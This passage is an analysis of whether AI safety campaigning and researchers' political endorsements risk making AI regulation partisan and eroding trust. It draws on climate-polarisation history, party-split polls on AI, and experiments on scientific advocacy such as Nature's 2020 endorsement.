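The effect might also fail here because people confuse PauseAI with PauseAI US. A moderate group gains from the comparison only if people can tell it apart from the radical one, and another participant in the discussion had disliked PauseAI, perhaps for more than a year, because of what PauseAI US did. One commenter proposed a deal in which Elmore would give up the PauseAI name and start a more confrontational group under another one. Both sides could then keep their tactics, and PauseAI would be more likely to look moderate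 beside the new group.

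## Does political action make AI risk partisan and cost researchers trust?

Polarisation here means that an issue becomes tied to one party and people take positions on it out of party loyalty. Campaigners can lose the support of half the country this way even if they are polite to everyone. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wants a treaty on AI, because the US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

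### How voters learn which side to take

Most people don't have firm opinions on most political issues. They take cues from politicians they trust, and so learn what a Democrat or a Republican is supposed to think. They also react against politicians they dislike. A Republican may turn against an idea because prominent Democrats have embraced it, even if Republican leaders have hardly mentioned it.

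The political scientists Merkley and Stecula (2020) think this reaction explains much of the growth in climate scepticism among Republicans. In *Party Cues in the News*, they compared nearly 200 opinion polls with what politicians were saying in the news. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democrats became more prominent in climate coverage. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans also became more sceptical of climate science when they saw that Democratic politicians endorsed it.

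Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, the researchers' longer account, argues that few voters heard climate denial from the news. It disputes the usual explanation for polarization, which blames oil companies and conservative think tanks for spreading doubt. Climate deniers appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles on climate change between 1984 and 2014. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, featured in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007, the year after he released a documentary. Under George W. Bush, less than 20% of Republican messages in the news cast doubt on the science, while at least 90% of Democratic messages supported it or called for action. Republican voters were therefore hearing a clearer message from Democrats than from their own party.

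The researchers accept that the companies may still have influenced Republican politicians. Cues from politicians also don't control every opinion. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives' doubts about global warming depend heavily on what politicians say, but their doubts about evolution don't. Opinions about AI are probably more like opinions about climate change, since most people hadn't thought much about AI before 2022 and no church had taught them what to believe about it.

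### What happened to environmentalism

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied the history of environmentalism partly for lessons about AI, argues that it didn't have to become left-wing, even though its usual calls for regulation can make it look naturally so. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* uses a 2021 survey to compare the United States with 16 other rich countries. Seven of the 17 had no significant gap between left and right on climate change, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea have about as much party conflict overall as the United States, but hardly any over the environment.

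The American gap is also recent. In 1990, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Republican support fell steeply over the next 20 years, while Democratic support stayed about the same. On Gallup's questions about global warming, the gap between the parties grew from 15 percentage points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

Heninger attributes this to particular people's choices. Ronald Reagan wanted smaller government but backed the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Environmentalists worked closely with Gore, then in Congress, without looking hard for an equally prominent Republican ally. In 1992 the Sierra Club and similar groups, which had mostly stayed out of party contests, endorsed Bill Clinton and Gore. Meanwhile, fossil fuel companies were allying with conservative think tanks.

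Clinton proposed an unpopular energy tax in 1993, and opposing it helped Republicans win the House the next year. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any treaty that limited emissions only from developed countries, but Clinton's administration agreed to one later that year, the Kyoto Protocol. Surveys before and after the debate over Kyoto found little change in overall opinion, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

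Allies and donors can also attach conditions to their support. A commenter on Raemon's post about a political bloc gave the example of the Sierra Club, where some members wanted to call for less immigration to limit population growth. David Gelbaum, who gave the club $200 million, warned that he would give nothing if it came out against immigration. His side won, and the commenter said this turned the club into a left-wing organisation with positions on many other subjects. The commenter thought this might have ruined environmentalism's standing on the right, though the money might also have let the club do things it couldn't otherwise have done. Many members opposed immigration limits anyway, so we can't tell how much Gelbaum's condition mattered, and one club can't explain a national trend. But people who cared about the environment and disagreed with the club's new positions had less reason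 to join.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 LessWrong post, advises AI safety campaigners to keep quiet about other causes for much the same reason. It warns that people are already starting to see AI safety as left-wing. Its advice would be hard to follow on LessWrong, where members like to debate many subjects.

Heninger concluded in AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* that polarisation did not bring environmentalists the victories that might have made it worthwhile. Congress passed far more major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s than in later decades, even counting amendments to existing laws. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but never ratified four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001.

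The timing fits Heninger's argument but doesn't prove it. Congress became more divided over almost everything in those decades, and the most popular environmental laws may simply have come first. The treaties are a clearer warning for AI. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, so each later president could decide whether to take part. Trump left, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Other countries would have little reason to trust a pause in AI development that depended on who was president.

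### Garrison's objection

*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 30 November 2026) argues that AI safety advocates worry too much about polarization. In garrison's view, embracing a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. Trump will probably be president for two more years, and he may be the only person who could order a halt to the most advanced AI development. Persuading him will probably take a dramatic rise in public attention to AI, and many of the people with the biggest audiences are partisans.

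His main examples are Trump's retreats on tariffs and on the federal immigration operation in Minneapolis, both of which followed fierce partisan criticism. They do show that attacks from the other party don't always make a president refuse to back down. But the tariffs had also alarmed investors, so retreating calmed the markets. garrison expects Trump to think that a halt to AI would hurt them. Both retreats also only required Trump to stop doing something unpopular, while a halt to AI would require him to start something difficult.

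Republican attacks on President Biden's handling of the Mexican border didn't make him want a looser border, and even some people on the left have criticised his policy. This supports the narrow claim that partisan criticism doesn't always backfire. But immigration is a poor model for keeping an issue bipartisan. According to AI Impacts, an analysis of polls from 1990 to 2010 found that the parties differed about as much in their concern about illegal immigration as in their concern about the environment.

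Senator Bernie Sanders's opposition to Flock cameras, which read car licence plates, is a closer parallel. Many right-wing users shared his statement with comments such as "Bernie sucks, but this is based". That is encouraging, but people who became less opposed to the cameras because of Sanders had little reason to post about it. Polls taken before and after his statement would be better evidence.

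garrison also expects that groups will rarely refuse money because the donor funds the other side too, unless the donor is a famous partisan such as George Soros. He is probably right, since companies routinely give to both parties. Gelbaum's warning concerned a different problem, which is what a group may have to do to keep the money. AI safety's largest donor could also become one of the exceptions. If Moskovitz ran for president, as Kuperman wants, Republican groups might think twice about taking his money.

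An experiment from October 2020 is harder to reconcile with the general claim. About two-thirds of Americans intended to get a Covid vaccine once one was available. *Endorsements vs. information* found that telling people Trump endorsed the vaccine cut that share by more than nine percentage points and divided them by party. Trump was an unusually divisive figure, and some people may have feared that he was rushing the vaccine out before the election. Still, wide support didn't prevent a partisan split over the vaccine, just as support from more than 70% of both parties hadn't prevented one over environmentalism.

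Both sides could be right over different periods. Republican support for environmental spending took 20 years to collapse, while garrison is thinking about the next two years. A surge of partisan attention might win a quick concession and still damage the cause later. People who expect the decisive AI systems before 2029 may accept that tradeoff, but it is a bad one for anyone who needs a treaty to last for decades. The two sides also agree on a good deal in practice. garrison wants to fund right-wing groups that worry about AI, and Heninger's most important advice is to find allies in both parties. They would disagree mainly about whether to welcome a loud Democratic champion before there is a Republican one.

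### Where AI stands now

AI divides the parties much less than the environment does. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, found that party had no significant effect on support for regulating AI once they allowed for age, education, ideology and similar differences. Newer figures come from a Fox News poll in May 2026, an October poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

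| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten humanity's future | Eichen and colleagues, 2025 | 60% | 53% |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, 2025 | 66% | 54% |
| Protecting the public interest should come first | Fox News, 2026 | 83% | 77% |
| Government should review the most advanced models before release | Fort Worth Star-Telegram, 2026 | 76% | 64% |
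| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times, 2026 | About 75% | About 50% |

The last gap is the widest, but the questions differ, so the table doesn't show that the parties are moving apart. Answers to a repeated question are better evidence of change. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. Republicans were also more likely to say that their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, by 44% to 35%. People who like an AI company may still take the danger seriously, but they could be less willing to restrict the company.

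The 12-point partisan gap on strict regulation is close to the 15-point gap that Gallup found on global warming in 1997. The comparison is rough, but it shows that a modest gap can later become a large one. A treaty may be especially vulnerable to partisan division, since six in ten Democrats told Fox News that the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

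Voters don't yet see AI as either party's issue. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump. Only 6 or 7% thought so about immigration. In the October poll, few people gave either party an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. AI placed 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's ranking, which helps explain why the parties haven't fought over it more. According to thezvi, Shor's polling also found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China.

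Politicians from both parties have taken up the issue. In 2025, a Republican spending bill would have penalised states that regulated AI. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In autumn 2026, the Republican senators Hawley and Cruz joined Democrats in warning about AI. An observer quoted by thezvi thought every senator at a hearing on rogue AI agents, including Hawley, wanted new laws and much stricter liability for developers.

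But most of the members of Congress who called for urgent action after Coxon's resignation were Democrats, and Trump has resisted slowing AI development because of competition with China. His poor rating on AI also gives Democrats a reason to campaign on the issue. If they do, Republican voters could hear a clear message from Democrats and a mixed one from their own party, as they did on climate change. Hawley and other worried Republicans are therefore particularly valuable to AI safety campaigners, as is anything that helps them keep speaking out.

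### What endorsing a candidate did to *Nature*

If researchers take political action, legislators and voters may stop trusting their findings. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* and analysed the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the others read about the journal's new visual design.

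Trump supporters who read about the endorsement considered *Nature* much less well informed. Their trust fell by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the bottom fifth. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11. In an audience split evenly between the two, average trust would have fallen by about 0.37.

The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to ask for *Nature*'s article on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. The share who asked for it was 37% without the endorsement and 14 percentage points lower with it. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, though only by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. *Nature* seems to have gained almost nothing in return, since Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

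Among Trump supporters, trust fell two to three times as much for those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as for those who were already sure it had happened. This suggests that people learned something about the journal and weren't just annoyed by a mention of politics. But the experiment measured only immediate reactions, and most voters never read about the endorsement.

### What advocating a policy did to scientists

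A 2017 study by John Kotcher and colleagues was more reassuring. They showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, according to IFLScience. The post took one of six forms, from reporting a finding to calling for a particular policy. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that five of the six did not harm the scientist's credibility. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants. Skeptical Science's *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* concludes that scientists can safely advocate many things as long as they avoid specific unpopular policies.

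Zhang explains the difference between the two results with climate scientist Simon Donner's scale of advocacy, which ranks supporting a policy below urging people to vote a certain way to get it. A reader can support a limit on emissions without changing parties, but a Trump supporter who sees the journal endorse Biden learns that it is on the other side. The explanation is plausible, though the experiments also differed in other ways. One used a famous journal during a pandemic that had become partisan, and the other used an unknown scientist. A more convincing test would show people the same researcher either supporting an AI bill or endorsing its sponsor.

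Newer experiments suggest that protest can also make people trust scientists somewhat less. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate two climate scientists, only one of whom was an activist. Among 491 people, a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians scored 5.44 out of 7 for competence, against 5.65 for one who gave public lectures. People agreed with both scientists about equally. Another 636 people rated a scientist arrested for blocking trains and a colleague who only taught and did research. The arrested scientist's findings scored 6.7 out of 10 for credibility, against 8.2 for the colleague's, and trust in the arrested scientist's whole field also fell slightly.

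Seeing the two scientists one after the other may have made the contrast sharper than it would be in real life. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, tested protests against oil and gas drilling with 2,856 Americans. They found no sign that a scientist who joined a protest lost more credibility than one who only endorsed it, but neither action reduced public support for drilling.

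### Forums, laboratories and individuals

LessWrong is more like *Nature* than like the lone scientist in Kotcher's study, because many people publish under its name. If its operators endorsed a candidate on the front page, the other party's supporters might trust all those people less, including any who opposed the endorsement. Outsiders already group them together. The political news site Talking Points Memo, for example, refers to rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as a single "nexus" found among both AI's developers and the people warning about it. A signed post on a member's personal blog carries less risk, because readers can see whose opinion it is and other members can disagree in the comments.

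A laboratory that tests AI systems needs both parties to believe its results. It can probably recommend reviews of new models before release without losing much trust, because most people in both parties want such reviews. Calling for a treaty would be riskier, and endorsing a candidate would give the candidate's opponents an easy reason to dismiss the laboratory's next report.

Anthropic's experience somewhat supports this distinction. The company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet in May 2026, according to Axios, its reputation score differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats. That was a month before the New York primary in which groups linked to Anthropic's money and staff backed a Democrat. If the gap is much wider in 2027, the election spending will be one likely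 cause.

How much trust a person risks by supporting a candidate depends largely on their work. An engineer who never speaks to legislators has little public trust to lose by supporting Bores or Wiener. A researcher who testifies before Congress has more to lose, and because both candidates are Democrats, supporting only them could look like supporting a party.

The vaccine experiment gives such researchers another reason to stay out of elections. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised people's willingness to get vaccinated by 5.5 percentage points, about equally in both parties. When people heard from both Fauci and Trump, Fauci's endorsement cancelled out the harm done by Trump's. If a partisan champion puts half the country off AI safety, experts whom both parties trust may be able to win some of those people back.
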